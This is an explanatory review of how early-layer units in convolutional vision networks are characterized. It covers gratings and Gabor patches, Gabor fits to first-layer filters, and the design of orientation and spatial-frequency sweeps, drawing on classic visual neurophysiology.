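# Characterizing early-layer vision units with gratings and Gabor patches

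## Vision units, gratings and the methods borrowed from neurophysiology

An image-recognition network labels a photograph by passing it through a stack of layers, each made up of many small computing elements called units. Characterizing a unit means finding out what in an image raises or lowers its output. Neurophysiologists have worked on the same problem in animals since the 1950s. They show an animal simple patterns, mostly bars and stripes, record from one cell in the visual cortex, and plot how its response changes as the pattern turns, narrows or shifts. Researchers can show the same patterns to a network and read the output of any unit. The early layers are the natural place to start because their units respond to small regions of the image and many of the weights form striped patterns.

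### What a unit computes

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) gives the standard description. The network applies a small grid of weights, called a filter, at every location in the image, and the results form a map with one value per location. This map is a channel, also called a "feature map" in many papers. A unit in a convolutional layer is a single position in one channel.

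The arithmetic for a single unit is short. Multiply each pixel value in a small window by the matching weight and add up the products. Add a constant, the bias. If the total is negative, replace it with zero, a step that goes by the name of rectification. In symbols,

$$r = \max\left(0,\; b + \sum_i w_i I_i\right)$$

where $I_i$ are the pixel values in the window (three per pixel in a colour image), $w_i$ the weights and $b$ the bias. Training sets the weights and the bias. Where a weight is positive, light raises the output, and where it is negative, light lowers it. If the weights add up to zero, a uniformly bright window and a uniformly dark one give the same output.

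AlexNet is the eight-layer network whose success in the 2012 ImageNet image-classification challenge made convolutional networks popular. Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so each has 363 weights. The 11 × 11 pixels that a first-layer unit covers are its receptive field, the region of the image that can change its response. A second-layer unit takes its inputs from a patch of neighbouring first-layer units, so its receptive field combines theirs, and receptive fields keep growing with depth.

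In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair count more than 1.5 million units in AlexNet, but nearly all of them are copies. The first layer repeats its 96 filters over a 55 × 55 grid, which makes 290,400 units. Two units in the same channel have the same weights and bias and differ only in the position of their windows, so a pattern produces the same response whichever unit it is centred on. Pospisil and colleagues therefore tested only the central unit of each convolutional channel, which left 22,096 units, including those in later layers. The shortcut fails near the edge of the image, where the receptive fields of deeper units extend past the border and the network fills in the missing values, usually with zeros.

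### Gratings and Gabor patches

A grating is a pattern of parallel stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave. With $x$ and $y$ as pixel coordinates measured from the centre of the receptive field,

$$I(x,y) = I_0\left[1 + C\cos\big(2\pi f(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta) + \varphi\big)\right]$$

Here $I_0$ is the mean brightness, and the experimenter varies the other parameters. Orientation, $\theta$, is defined here as the direction in which the brightness changes, so $\theta = 0$ gives vertical stripes. Papers differ on this convention, which matters when comparing their plots. Spatial frequency, $f$, sets how narrow the stripes are. At 0.1 cycles per pixel there is one light-dark pair every ten pixels, or about 23 pairs across AlexNet's 227-pixel input. The finest grating a pixel grid can show is 0.5 cycles per pixel, where light and dark pixels alternate. Phase, $\varphi$, only shifts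 the stripes sideways, so a light stripe lies on the centre at 0° and a dark one at 180°. Contrast, $C$, runs from 0, a plain grey field, to 1, where the dark stripes are black.

A grating fills the whole picture. A Gabor patch has the same stripes but fades to grey away from its centre, because a Gaussian envelope multiplies the wave:

$$G(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2} - \frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x' + \varphi)$$

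with $x' = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta$ measured across the stripes and $y' = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta$ along them. The picture itself is $I_0(1 + C\,G)$. The envelope widths $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set how far the patch extends in each direction. A wide envelope leaves many stripes visible and the patch looks like a grating; a narrow one leaves a single light stripe with a dark one on either side. Narrowing the envelope also blurs the spatial frequency. A patch with $f = 0.1$ and $\sigma_x = 5$ pixels contains frequencies spread over about 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling), measured at half the peak height. Shrink $\sigma_x$ to 3.5 pixels and the spread grows to about 1.7 octaves.

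The formula for $G$ can also describe the weights of a filter instead of the brightness of a picture. First-layer filters in trained networks often resemble this Gabor function.

Sine waves are convenient probes for a unit that computes a weighted sum. Put a grating into the sum and the total before rectification comes out as

$$B + I_0\,C\,A(f,\theta)\cos(\varphi + \psi)$$

where $B$ is the total for a plain grey field, bias included, and $\psi$ is an offset that depends on the filter and on the grating's frequency and orientation. As the stripes slide through one full cycle, the total rises and falls once. $A$ says how far it swings, and it equals the strength of that particular sine wave in the weights (the amplitude of their Fourier transform). A plot of the unit's response against one stimulus parameter, such as $\theta$ or $f$, with the others fixed, is a tuning curve. The preferred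 orientation or frequency is the value at its peak.

For a first-layer unit, one can calculate the whole response curve from the weights without showing it any images. In deeper layers, the inputs have already been rectified, so the formula no longer holds and one has to measure the curve.

### From bars to gratings

*A computational theory of visual receptive fields* traces the term "receptive field" to Sherrington, who used it for the area of the body surface where a stimulus could cause a reflex, and then to Hartline, who applied it to the retina. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, later applied it to single cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area that processes images. They began by shining small spots of light into the eyes of anaesthetized cats. The spots had worked well on retinal cells but produced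 little response in cortical cells.

In *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalled how he and Wiesel found a cell that responded to lines. They had been recording from it for three or four hours without progress when it began to fire rapidly as they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the ophthalmoscope, the instrument they used to project spots onto the cat's retina. The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow of the slide's edge, not to the dot, and only within a narrow range of orientations.

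In their 1959 paper, Hubel and Wiesel studied 45 cells, each for between two and nine hours. One cell responded strongly to a vertical slit of light, 1° wide and 8° long, but not at all to the same slit turned horizontal. They explained this with a map of the cell's receptive field, in which light excited the cell in an upright central strip and inhibited it in a region on either side. A vertical slit fits inside the strip, but a horizontal one covers a little of the strip and a lot of the inhibitory regions, so excitation and inhibition cancel. The map amounts to the weighted sum described on the previous pages, with positive weights in the middle and negative weights on either side.

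Three years later Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, classified 303 cells as simple (233) or complex (70). A simple cell's field divides into excitatory and inhibitory areas, and a map of these areas can be used to roughly predict the cell's response to other shapes. A complex cell's responses can't be predicted from a map made with spots, and a slit at the right orientation evokes a response almost anywhere in its field. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell collects input from several simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions. The counts are uncertain because they studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli and allowed that some of those might have proved complex on closer study.

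Designers of artificial networks adopted that proposal directly. According to Lindsay, Fukushima's 1980 Neocognitron alternated layers modelled on simple and complex cells, and today's convolutional networks descend from it. A convolutional network has small receptive fields, repeated across the image and pooled over position, because its designers built it that way, so these features are no evidence that it resembles a brain. The orientations of its filters, however, come from training, which makes orientation tuning more interesting to measure.

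Bars gave good qualitative descriptions, but physiologists turned to gratings for quantitative ones. De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell (1982), in *Spatial Frequency Selectivity of Cells in Macaque Visual Cortex*, recorded from monkeys while gratings drifted across each cell's receptive field. They first found the best orientation and drift rate, kept those fixed, and then tried several spatial frequencies at several contrasts each. For each frequency, they worked out the contrast the cell needed to reach a set level of response. The reciprocal of that contrast is the cell's contrast sensitivity at that frequency. They then varied the orientation. Orientation tuning is the subject of a companion paper, *The orientation and direction selectivity of cells in macaque visual cortex* (De Valois, Yund and Hepler, 1982). The full set of tests took several hours per cell.

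Their worked example shows how to read a bandwidth, the width of a tuning curve at half its peak height. If sensitivity peaks at 50 for a grating of 7 cycles per degree of visual angle and drops to 25 at 5 and 10 cycles per degree, the bandwidth is one octave, because 10 is double 5. The median bandwidth was 1.4 octaves for simple cells and 1.5 for complex cells, and individual cells ranged from 0.6 to more than 2.5. They no longer needed a map to tell simple cells from complex ones, because they could measure how strongly the response to a drifting grating rises and falls as the stripes pass, relative to its mean (now usually written as the F1/F0 ratio).

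De Valois and colleagues also argued for using gratings rather than bars. A bar contains a broad range of spatial frequencies, as a click contains a broad range of sound frequencies, so they called bars "spatial clicks". A cell tuned to a narrow band of spatial frequencies will respond to bars of many widths, so its tuning curve for bar width is broad and not very informative. They also suggested that V1 analyses images into spatial frequencies, but gratings can be used for measurement whether or not that is true.

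Their procedure measured the frequency curve only at the best orientation, so it didn't show how frequency tuning might change at other orientations. Webster and De Valois (1985), in *Relationship between spatial-frequency and orientation tuning of striate-cortex cells*, pointed out that with the receptive-field shapes classically attributed to these cells, the preferred frequency would shift considerably as the orientation changed, and they tested many combinations of the two in cats. Jones, Stepnoski and Palmer (1987), in *The two-dimensional spectral structure of simple receptive fields in cat striate cortex*, tested each of 36 simple cells with gratings from a full 16 × 16 array of frequencies and orientations, or 256 different gratings per cell. Testing that many is laborious in a cat but trivial in a network.

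### What carries over to a network

Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, are among those who have applied the physiologists' procedure to network units, where most of its practical difficulties disappear. The experimenter can show any number of stimuli of any kind and measure every unit. The same picture always gives the same output, so there is no need to average over repeats. In an animal, the choice of electrode affects which cells are sampled, and this can change the results considerably. De Valois and colleagues found 61% simple cells, compared with about 12% in Hubel and Wiesel's earlier monkey recordings. One explanation De Valois's group offered was that their finer electrodes picked up smaller cells.

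The units' lack of noise complicates comparisons with real neurons, though. Pospisil and colleagues measured how well a model of curvature tuning fitted units in AlexNet and neurons in V4, a later visual area than V1. On the raw data, the model fitted the typical unit in every layer after the first somewhat better than the typical neuron. After they corrected for the neurons' trial-to-trial variability, the model fitted the neurons better than the units in any layer.

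The evidence suggests that early layers respond strongly to artificial patterns even when the network was trained on photographs. Pospisil and colleagues showed AlexNet 362 plain white shapes on black. In the convolutional layers, the shapes typically drove a range of responses at least as large as photographs did. In the last, fully connected layers, the range fell to between a third and a half of that for photographs. These stimuli were shapes, not gratings, but gratings are if anything closer to the striped filters of the first layer.

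Some of what physiologists measure has no counterpart in a network. Neurons fire spikes over time, but a unit in an ordinary image network gives one number per picture. A drifting grating therefore becomes a set of still gratings at successive phases, and drift speed and direction no longer apply. Networks also have only pixels, not degrees of visual angle. To compare preferred frequencies with an animal's, researchers have to choose how many pixels make a degree, and this choice scales every unit's preferred frequency by the same factor. It doesn't affect orientations or bandwidths in octaves.

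Spontaneous firing is harder to carry over to vision units. The cells in Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper fired about 0.1 to 10 times a second with no change in the light, so inhibition showed up as a drop below a cell's usual rate. A unit's output for a plain grey field can serve as a baseline, but after rectification that output is often exactly zero and cannot go lower. Reading the total before rectification solves this. Physiologists had the same problem with cells that rarely fired, and Hubel and Wiesel solved it by stimulating an excitatory region first, so that there was some firing to suppress.

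Rectification affects bandwidths too. De Valois and colleagues measured the contrast needed to produce a fixed response. In a network it is simpler to fix the contrast and plot the response, but the two methods can give different bandwidths for the same unit. Suppose plain grey gives a total of −4 and the best grating adds 10, for an output of 6. Half of that is 3, which requires a grating that adds 7. The half-height points of the curve therefore lie where the filter's own response has fallen to 70% of its peak rather than 50%, so the curve is narrower than the filter's own tuning. A more negative bias would narrow it further with no change in the weights. The fixed-response method avoids this problem, at least for a first-layer unit, because the contrast required there is inversely proportional to $A$ whatever the bias.

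Most people who interpret vision networks start with photographs instead of gratings. They run a large collection through the network, keep the images or crops that give a unit its largest responses, and have a person or a model write a short caption such as "diagonal stripes". This works at any depth and doesn't require guessing in advance which features matter. But Harris and colleagues describe the search for the most exciting patches as resource-intensive, and it finds only what excites a unit, not what inhibits it. Hubel and Wiesel had a similar problem with complex cells, which they could describe only by searching for effective stimuli. They warned that this risks over- or underestimating how complex the best stimulus is. A tuning curve gives the preferred orientation in degrees, the width of the peak, and the stimuli that don't activate the unit, but only along the parameters the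 experimenter chose to vary. A unit that responds mainly to something other than stripes may still produce a curve with a clear peak. What does a description in orientation, frequency and phase add to a set of photographs and a caption, and for which units does it mislead?

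## Evidence from the weights: fitting Gabor functions to first-layer filters

The weights of a first-layer unit determine its response to every grating, and before rectification, its responses to gratings determine its response to any other image. Chowers and Weiss (2022) start from the same fact in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* and treat the whole first layer as a bank of filters with a measurable sensitivity to each spatial frequency.

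The calculation is a Fourier transform of the weights $w(x,y)$:

$$W(u,v) = \sum_{x,y} w(x,y)\, e^{-2\pi i (ux + vy)}$$

Here $u = f\cos\theta$ and $v = f\sin\theta$ are the grating's frequencies along the two pixel axes. $W$ is a complex number whose magnitude $A(f,\theta)$ is the amplitude of the total's oscillation as the stripes slide past. The negative of its angle is the offset $\psi$. The largest output over all grating phases is $\max(0,\; B + I_0 C\,|W|)$. The tuning curves can therefore be read from a map of $|W|$. A circle around the origin gives the orientation curve at one frequency, and a straight line outwards from the origin gives the frequency curve at one orientation.

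The discrete Fourier transform of an 11 × 11 filter is an 11 × 11 map with steps of 1/11, or about 0.09 cycles per pixel, which is too coarse for reading off a preferred frequency. The usual remedy is to pad the filter with zeros, say to 128 × 128, which reduces the step to about 0.008 cycles per pixel. Padding interpolates between the original points but adds no information about the filter.

This map is complete, but it holds thousands of values per filter and is hard to compare, so a Gabor fit replaces it with eight numbers.

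### The fit, step by step

*Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields* (Ringach, 2002) fits Gabor functions to receptive fields in monkey V1, and the same method works for filter weights. The fitted function $g(x,y)$ is the Gabor function $G$ given earlier, multiplied by a height $K$ and centred on a movable point $(x_0, y_0)$. Its eight free parameters are $K$, $x_0$, $y_0$, the orientation $\theta$, the two envelope widths, the frequency $f$ and the phase $\varphi$. Earlier fits to cat cells by Jones and Palmer (1987) included a ninth parameter that lets the envelope tilt relative to the stripes. Ringach found that it helped in only a few cases and left it out.

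A filter applied to colour images has three sets of weights, but $g$ describes only one. The simplest way to combine them is to add the red, green and blue weights at each pixel. A grey pixel has the same value in all three channels, so this sum is exactly the filter applied to a black-and-white grating. (Many networks divide each channel by a constant before the first layer, in which case the weights need to be divided by the same constants before they are added.) Adding the weights can hide the structure of colour-opponent filters. If the red weights are the exact negative of the green ones and the blue ones are zero, the sum is zero everywhere and there is nothing to fit, however strong the stripes. V1 has cells with a related arrangement. De and Horwitz (2021), in *Spatial receptive field structure of double-opponent cells in macaque V1*, studied cells whose receptive fields are opponent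 across both cone types and locations.

The alternative is to fit the Gabor function to a single spatial pattern that all three colour channels share. The 363 weights of an AlexNet filter form a table with 121 rows, one per pixel, and three columns, one per colour. A singular value decomposition finds the spatial pattern and the mixture of colours whose product comes closest to this table. It also gives the fraction of the total squared weight that this product accounts for. If the fraction is low, the filter has different patterns in different colours and no single Gabor function can describe it.

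The fit needs good starting values because a least-squares routine improves a guess by small steps and easily gets stuck on striped patterns. If the starting frequency is slightly wrong, the model's stripes fall out of step with the filter's after a few cycles, and a small correction can then make the match worse. The peak of $|W|$ gives good first guesses for $f$ and $\theta$. The starting centre is the average pixel position, weighted by the squared filter weights. The starting envelope widths are $\sqrt{2}$ times the spread of the squared weights around that centre, because squaring a Gaussian makes it narrower by that factor.

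Height and phase need no guess at all. Since

$$K\cos(2\pi f x' + \varphi) = a\cos(2\pi f x') + b\sin(2\pi f x')$$

with $a = K\cos\varphi$ and $b = -K\sin\varphi$, ordinary linear regression finds the best $a$ and $b$ for any given values of the other six parameters. The search only has to cover those six. It adjusts them until the sum of squared differences, $S = \sum (w - g)^2$, stops falling. It is wise to set limits, for instance no envelope much wider than the filter itself, and to run the search from several starting points.

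The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained, $R^2 = 1 - S/\sum(w - \bar w)^2$, where $\bar w$ is the mean weight. Some papers instead report the correlation $r$ between filter and fit, which is a larger number for the same fit. A correlation of 0.9, for example, corresponds to 81% of the variance. Measurements from recorded cells contain noise, so Ringach divided the variance of the residual by the variance of the measured map minus an estimate of its noise. Network weights contain no measurement noise, so they don't need this correction, and whatever the fit misses is part of the filter.

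### Frequency bandwidth from the fitted parameters

The Fourier transform of a wave under a Gaussian envelope is a Gaussian bump centred on the wave's frequency. At the preferred orientation, and writing $\sigma$ for $\sigma_x$, the amplitude at frequency $u$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-2\pi^2\sigma^2 (u - f)^2\right)$$

This falls to half its peak where $2\pi^2\sigma^2(u-f)^2 = \ln 2$, which gives two frequencies, $u = f \pm \sqrt{\ln 2/2}\,/(\pi\sigma)$. The bandwidth in octaves is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Multiplying top and bottom by $\pi\sigma$ gives

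$$\text{bandwidth} = \log_2\left[\frac{\pi f\sigma + \sqrt{\ln 2/2}}{\pi f\sigma - \sqrt{\ln 2/2}}\right]$$

For a Gabor function with $f = 0.2$ cycles per pixel and $\sigma = 2.5$ pixels, $\pi f \sigma = 1.571$. Adding and subtracting $\sqrt{\ln 2/2} = 0.589$ gives 2.160 and 0.982. Their ratio is 2.20, so the bandwidth is $\log_2 2.20$, or about 1.14 octaves. The two half-height frequencies are 0.125 and 0.275 cycles per pixel.

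The bandwidth depends only on the product $f\sigma$, the number of cycles of the wave in one envelope width. At $f\sigma = 1$ the bandwidth is 0.55 octaves, and at 0.5 it is 1.14. It rises steeply below that, to 2.8 octaves at 0.25 and 4.9 at 0.2. At about 0.187 the denominator reaches zero and the formula breaks down, because the bump is so wide that it does not fall below half its height even at zero frequency. Such a filter is low-pass, so it responds to broad shading as well as to stripes.

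The formula also ignores the second bump that a real-valued filter has at $-f$. When $f\sigma$ is small, the two bumps overlap, and the effect on bandwidth depends on phase. At $f\sigma = 0.25$, for example, the formula gives 2.8 octaves for any phase. If the filter is odd-symmetric, with a light stripe on one side of the centre and a dark stripe on the other, the bumps cancel at zero frequency and the true bandwidth is about 2.3 octaves. If the filter has a light stripe in the middle, the bumps add, and the curve never drops to half its peak on the low-frequency side. For filters this broad, it is better to measure the bandwidth directly on the map of $|W|$.

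### The standard set by cortical cells

Jones and Palmer made the best-known test of the Gabor function on real cells, using cat simple cells that they and Stepnoski had also tested with gratings. They fitted a Gabor function to each receptive field by least squares and could not distinguish the remaining error from random error. They concluded that the function is a useful and reasonably accurate description of most spatial aspects of these receptive fields. This is strong evidence that the function fits the cells, but the result is hard to apply to a network because noise in the recordings can hide a small misfit.

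Ringach's measurements in macaque monkeys give a more detailed standard. He recorded from each cell while presenting a random sequence of gratings of different frequencies, orientations and phases, and correlated the appearance of each grating with the cell's firing. Those correlations estimate the Fourier coefficients of the receptive field, so adding the gratings together, each weighted by its coefficient, produces a map of the field. For a network filter, the weights are already known and the Fourier coefficients are calculated from them. Small eye movements can ruin a map made from recordings. Ringach discarded 37 of 107 measurements because the eyes were unstable or the fits changed between the two halves of the data, which left 70 cells.

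Gabor functions also fitted these cells well. Ringach plotted $n_x = \sigma_x f$ against $n_y = \sigma_y f$, the width and length of the envelope measured in cycles of the wave. The cells lay close to a single curve instead of spreading across the plot. The curve ran from round blobs near the origin to fields with several long stripes further out. The phases clustered around even symmetry (a stripe in the middle) and odd symmetry (an edge in the middle), and the sharply tuned cells tended to be odd. Jones and Palmer, by contrast, had found a uniform spread of phases in cats.

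Ringach then applied the same analysis to filters from independent component analysis and sparse coding, two theories of V1 that derive filters by optimizing how efficiently they represent natural images. Both produced filters with more stripes than the cells had, and neither produced the broadly tuned, low-pass blobs that are common in monkey V1. So a set of filters can look convincingly Gabor-like and still have the wrong mixture of shapes. The distribution of $n_x$, $n_y$ and phase is a much better test of whether a network resembles cortex than the average quality of the fit.

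### What the filters of trained networks look like

AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters are the usual illustration. Pospisil and colleagues printed all of them and noted, without giving a count, that many are limited to a band of spatial frequencies and orientations, like many V1 receptive fields. They stretched the contrast of each filter separately to bring out its pattern, so in the pictures a filter with tiny weights looks as bold as one with large weights.

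Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI sorted the units in the first five layers of InceptionV1, an image-classification network from Google, into families. According to *Distill*, a summary of the work in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, 85% of the 64 first-layer filters detect either lines (the Gabor filters) or contrasting colours, which leaves nine or ten others. Many of the filters in these two families only roughly match a textbook Gabor or colour-contrast filter. Most of the Gabor filters come in pairs with opposite signs, so one responds where the other gives zero. The second layer combines such pairs into units that are less sensitive to phase.

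People defined these families by examining the units, without a numerical threshold for how well a Gabor function had to fit, so the 85% is not comparable with a figure for variance explained. Dynamically Typed also reports the concern of Olah's group that a taxonomy like this may be helpful to people but somewhat arbitrary.

In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) fitted Gabor functions numerically. They trained a network on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The network has 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, preceded by an extra layer with one 11 × 11 filter. The extra layer was meant to model the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and V1, and after training its filter had become a round spot with an opposing surround. The correlation between the 7 ×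 7 filters and their Gabor fits averaged 92.6%, which means the fits explained roughly 86% of the variance.

However, that average covers only the 48 best-fitting filters out of 64. Bertoni and colleagues dropped the rest, noting that some filters had more complex shapes, neither Gabor-like nor simple blobs. In a second network without the extra layer, the striped filters were mixed with blobs. The paper shows this in a picture but gives no fit figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

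The extra layer ends in rectification, so the 7 × 7 filters receive rectified input, as a deeper layer's filters do. Their Gabor parameters still describe the weights correctly but no longer predict the units' responses to gratings.

The closest fits come from Gao, Xie and colleagues (2019), *Learning vector representation of local content and matrix representation of local motion*, which trained a linear layer to represent local displacements rather than to classify images. The training data were pairs of images in which the second was a slightly distorted copy of the first. The layer had to encode each patch so that a matrix for the known displacement would turn the first code into the second. It learned 80 filters of 16 × 16 pixels, and Gabor functions explained 96% of their variance on average. The phases clustered near even and odd symmetry, as in Ringach's monkey data.

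The mean frequency bandwidth was 1.13 octaves, with most filters between 0.5 and 2.5. Gao's group compares this with a mean of 1.32 octaves in cats and a median of 1.4 in macaques, and calls the match reasonable. The averages are close, but the filters ranged from 0.12 to 4.67 octaves and the cells only from about 0.4 to 2.6. Both extremes in the filters probably come more from the fitting than from the filters themselves. By the bandwidth formula, 0.12 octaves requires $f\sigma$ of about 4.5. Even at 0.5 cycles per pixel, that makes $\sigma$ 9 pixels in a window only 16 pixels wide, so the fitted function is effectively a grating cut off by the window. A bandwidth of 4.67 octaves puts $f\sigma$ at about 0.20, close to the value where the formula diverges.

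Gao and colleagues also trained the model on images restricted to a band of frequencies, and the variance explained by the Gabor fits fell to 83%. They used the resulting filters for their Ringach-style plot of envelope shapes and found them closer to the macaque cells than sparse-coding filters are. A better Gabor fit evidently doesn't guarantee a better match to cortex.

### What a good fit does not prove

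A close Gabor fit is weak evidence when the filter is small. Chowers and Weiss point out that many successful networks use 3 × 3 filters in the first layer. Such a filter has nine weights per colour channel, and the Gabor function has eight parameters, so the fit will be close for almost any set of weights. A 7 × 7 filter has 49 weights per channel and AlexNet's 11 × 11 filters have 121, so a good fit is stronger evidence at these sizes. A sensible control is to run the same fitting routine on random filters of the same size and similar smoothness, and compare their fits with those of the trained filters.

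A good fit also doesn't show that a filter detects stripes. When $f\sigma$ is small, the Gabor function becomes a blob, and the fitted orientation may be nearly meaningless. In *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019), the networks have layers that can learn only Gabor functions, yet the filters include blobs as well as edges and bars of various sizes, much like those of the ordinary AlexNet.

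The residual may matter more than its size suggests. Correlation and $R^2$ treat all weights alike, but photographs contain far more energy at low spatial frequencies than at high ones, because the amplitude of a sine-wave component falls roughly in inverse proportion to its frequency. If a fit explains 96% of a filter's variance, the missing 4% might sit at a fifth of the preferred frequency. Photographs have about 25 times as much power there, so the residual would contribute about as much to the unit's output as the fitted part. Adding the same constant to every weight also leaves the correlation unchanged, even though it makes the unit respond to overall brightness.

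The fits alone do not show whether later layers use the residual. On several datasets, the Gabor-layer networks reached accuracies close to those of standard networks, and sometimes higher. This is good evidence that a network can do without non-Gabor structure in its first-layer filters. It is weaker evidence about a network that already has such residuals, because the later layers of the Gabor-layer networks learned to work with Gabor filters. A more direct test would be to replace each first-layer filter in a trained network with its fitted Gabor function, leave everything else unchanged, and measure the loss in accuracy.

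Chowers and Weiss measured how sensitive the first layer as a whole is to each frequency, and found a peak at intermediate frequencies in every trained network. The profiles of networks trained from different random starting weights correlated at 0.97 or higher, and training on randomly assigned labels produced nearly the same profile. Recognition in deep networks does not depend heavily on this peak, because later layers can adapt. When Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at its random initial weights, which are about equally sensitive to all frequencies, and trained only the rest, deep networks performed almost as well as when every layer was trained.

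Their explanation lies in the images and the training procedure. For a simplified linear network, they derived that after $t$ training steps the sensitivity to a component of strength $\lambda$ in the training images is proportional to

$$\frac{\left|1 - (1 - \eta\lambda^2)^t\right|}{\lambda}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Early in training this is roughly proportional to $\lambda$, so the low frequencies, which are strongest in photographs, dominate. After very long training it approaches $1/\lambda$ and favours the weak high frequencies. Real training stops somewhere in between, which leaves a peak in the middle. The formula also fits the profiles of ordinary nonlinear networks well. It covers only the layer's total sensitivity, though, and different sets of filters can share the same total, so it does not explain why individual filters take the shape of Gabor functions.

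Finally, fitting filters one at a time assumes that the individual filter is the right thing to describe. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the same five InceptionV1 layers that Olah's group had sorted. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns, or features, from a larger learned set. In every layer, including the first, Gorton found at least one interpretable feature that no single unit represents cleanly. Gorton calls this a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic count. The difference is also limited in the first layer because, at least before rectification, any weighted sum of filters is itself a filter, and one can take its Fourier transform or fit a Gabor function to it in the same way.

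## Evidence from sweeps of orientation and spatial frequency

Beyond the first layer, researchers can't read a unit's tuning curves directly from the weights, so they have to show the network gratings and record how the unit responds. In this experiment, called a sweep, orientation, spatial frequency and phase each step through a fixed list of values. Reducing the hundreds or thousands of responses to a curve, and then to a single number, is harder than making the gratings, because each step allows several reasonable choices that can give very different results for the same unit.

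### From receptive field to tuning curve

A sweep begins with the unit's receptive field, whose width has an upper limit set by the architecture. If neighbouring positions in a layer's input lie $s$ pixels apart in the image and the layer combines $k$ of them in each direction, the receptive field grows by $(k-1)s$ pixels. AlexNet's first-layer units have receptive fields 11 pixels wide, spaced 4 pixels apart. A pooling step, which keeps the largest of 3 × 3 neighbouring outputs, adds 2 × 4 = 8 pixels and leaves its outputs 8 pixels apart. The second layer's filters span five of these outputs in each direction, which adds 4 × 8 = 32 pixels, so its receptive fields are 11 + 8 + 32 = 51 pixels wide.

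The region that noticeably affects a unit's output can be smaller, since weights near the edge may be close to zero. Harris and colleagues mapped this region with the gradient, the change in a unit's output for a tiny change in each pixel. They calculated it for a nearly blank image with every pixel set to 0.01. This small positive value kept their units out of the range where rectification sets both the output and the gradient to zero.

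*End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) used gratings at eight angles and a single wavelength of 3 pixels, which fits more than one cycle into each first-layer receptive field. A unit that responds best to wider stripes is therefore tested far from its best frequency. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) suspected that standard networks favour high frequencies. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, they used 1,000 Gabor patches with ten orientations, ten frequencies and ten phases.

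Coverage varies across three other grids. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (Jang and Tong, 2024) measured frequency tuning in convolutional networks. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to predict the activity of mouse visual cortex and then tested them. *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) tested vision transformers, newer networks that divide the image into square patches.

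| Source | Orientations | Phases | Frequencies | Range, cycles per pixel | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and Tong | 15 | 4 | 25 | 0.02–0.5 | 1,500 |
| Lima and colleagues | 16 | 16 | 8 | 0.01–0.32 | 2,048 |
| Mohan and colleagues | 36 | 4 | 5 | about 0.004–0.023 | 720 |

The last range is for 14-pixel patches in a 224-pixel image, and the reason it is so low comes up below.

Both ends of the frequency range can cause problems. At 0.5 cycles per pixel, vertical or horizontal stripes vanish at two of Jang and Tong's four phases, because every pixel falls where the wave crosses its mean. At 0.01 cycles per pixel, less than one cycle fits into the 80 × 60 pixel images that Lima's group used, so the image's mean brightness depends on the stripes' orientation and phase. It can differ from grey by up to 23% of the stripes' amplitude when they are vertical and 50% when they are horizontal.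 A unit that responds only to overall brightness could then appear tuned to orientation. A round Gabor patch that fades out before the edge of the image avoids this, since rotating it doesn't change its mean brightness.

The experimenter also has to choose whether to record responses before rectification, where suppression is still visible, or after it, which gives the values that later layers receive, though saving both takes little extra effort.

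This choice affects how to combine the phases. Suppose a unit's total varies with the grating's phase $\varphi$ as $B + A\cos\varphi$. Averaging over evenly spaced phases cancels the cosine and leaves $B$, the response to plain grey, at every orientation, so even a sharply tuned linear filter would have a flat orientation curve. Lima's group averaged signed outputs over 16 phases, so their orientation curves contain only the part of the response that survives this cancellation. Averaging rectified outputs keeps some of the tuning, because the negative half of the cycle no longer cancels the positive half.

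Mohan's group used the root mean square instead. With four phases a quarter of a cycle apart, it comes to

$$\bar r = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{\varphi} r(\varphi)^2} = \sqrt{B^2 + \tfrac{A^2}{2}}$$

If $B$ is zero, this is proportional to $A$ and doesn't depend on where the stripes start, so four phases are enough for a linear unit. But a large $B$ hides the tuning. With $B = 10$, a swing of $A = 4$ raises the result only from 10 to 10.4. Squaring also removes the sign, so a grating that drives a unit to −5 counts the same as one that drives it to 5.

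To get an orientation curve from the responses at each orientation and frequency, one has to pick a frequency or average over them. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) picks the frequency with the largest response and then tests 36 orientations at that frequency. Mohan's group chose the frequency at which the unit was most selective for orientation. A unit that responds strongly to broad stripes at any orientation and weakly to narrow stripes at only one would be poorly tuned by the first rule and sharply tuned by the second. Lima's group averaged over all eight frequencies, so responses far from the preferred frequency can weaken the measured tuning. Harris and colleagues plotted the curve once at the frequency and phase of the strongest response and again at those of the weakest, which also shows what suppresses the unit.

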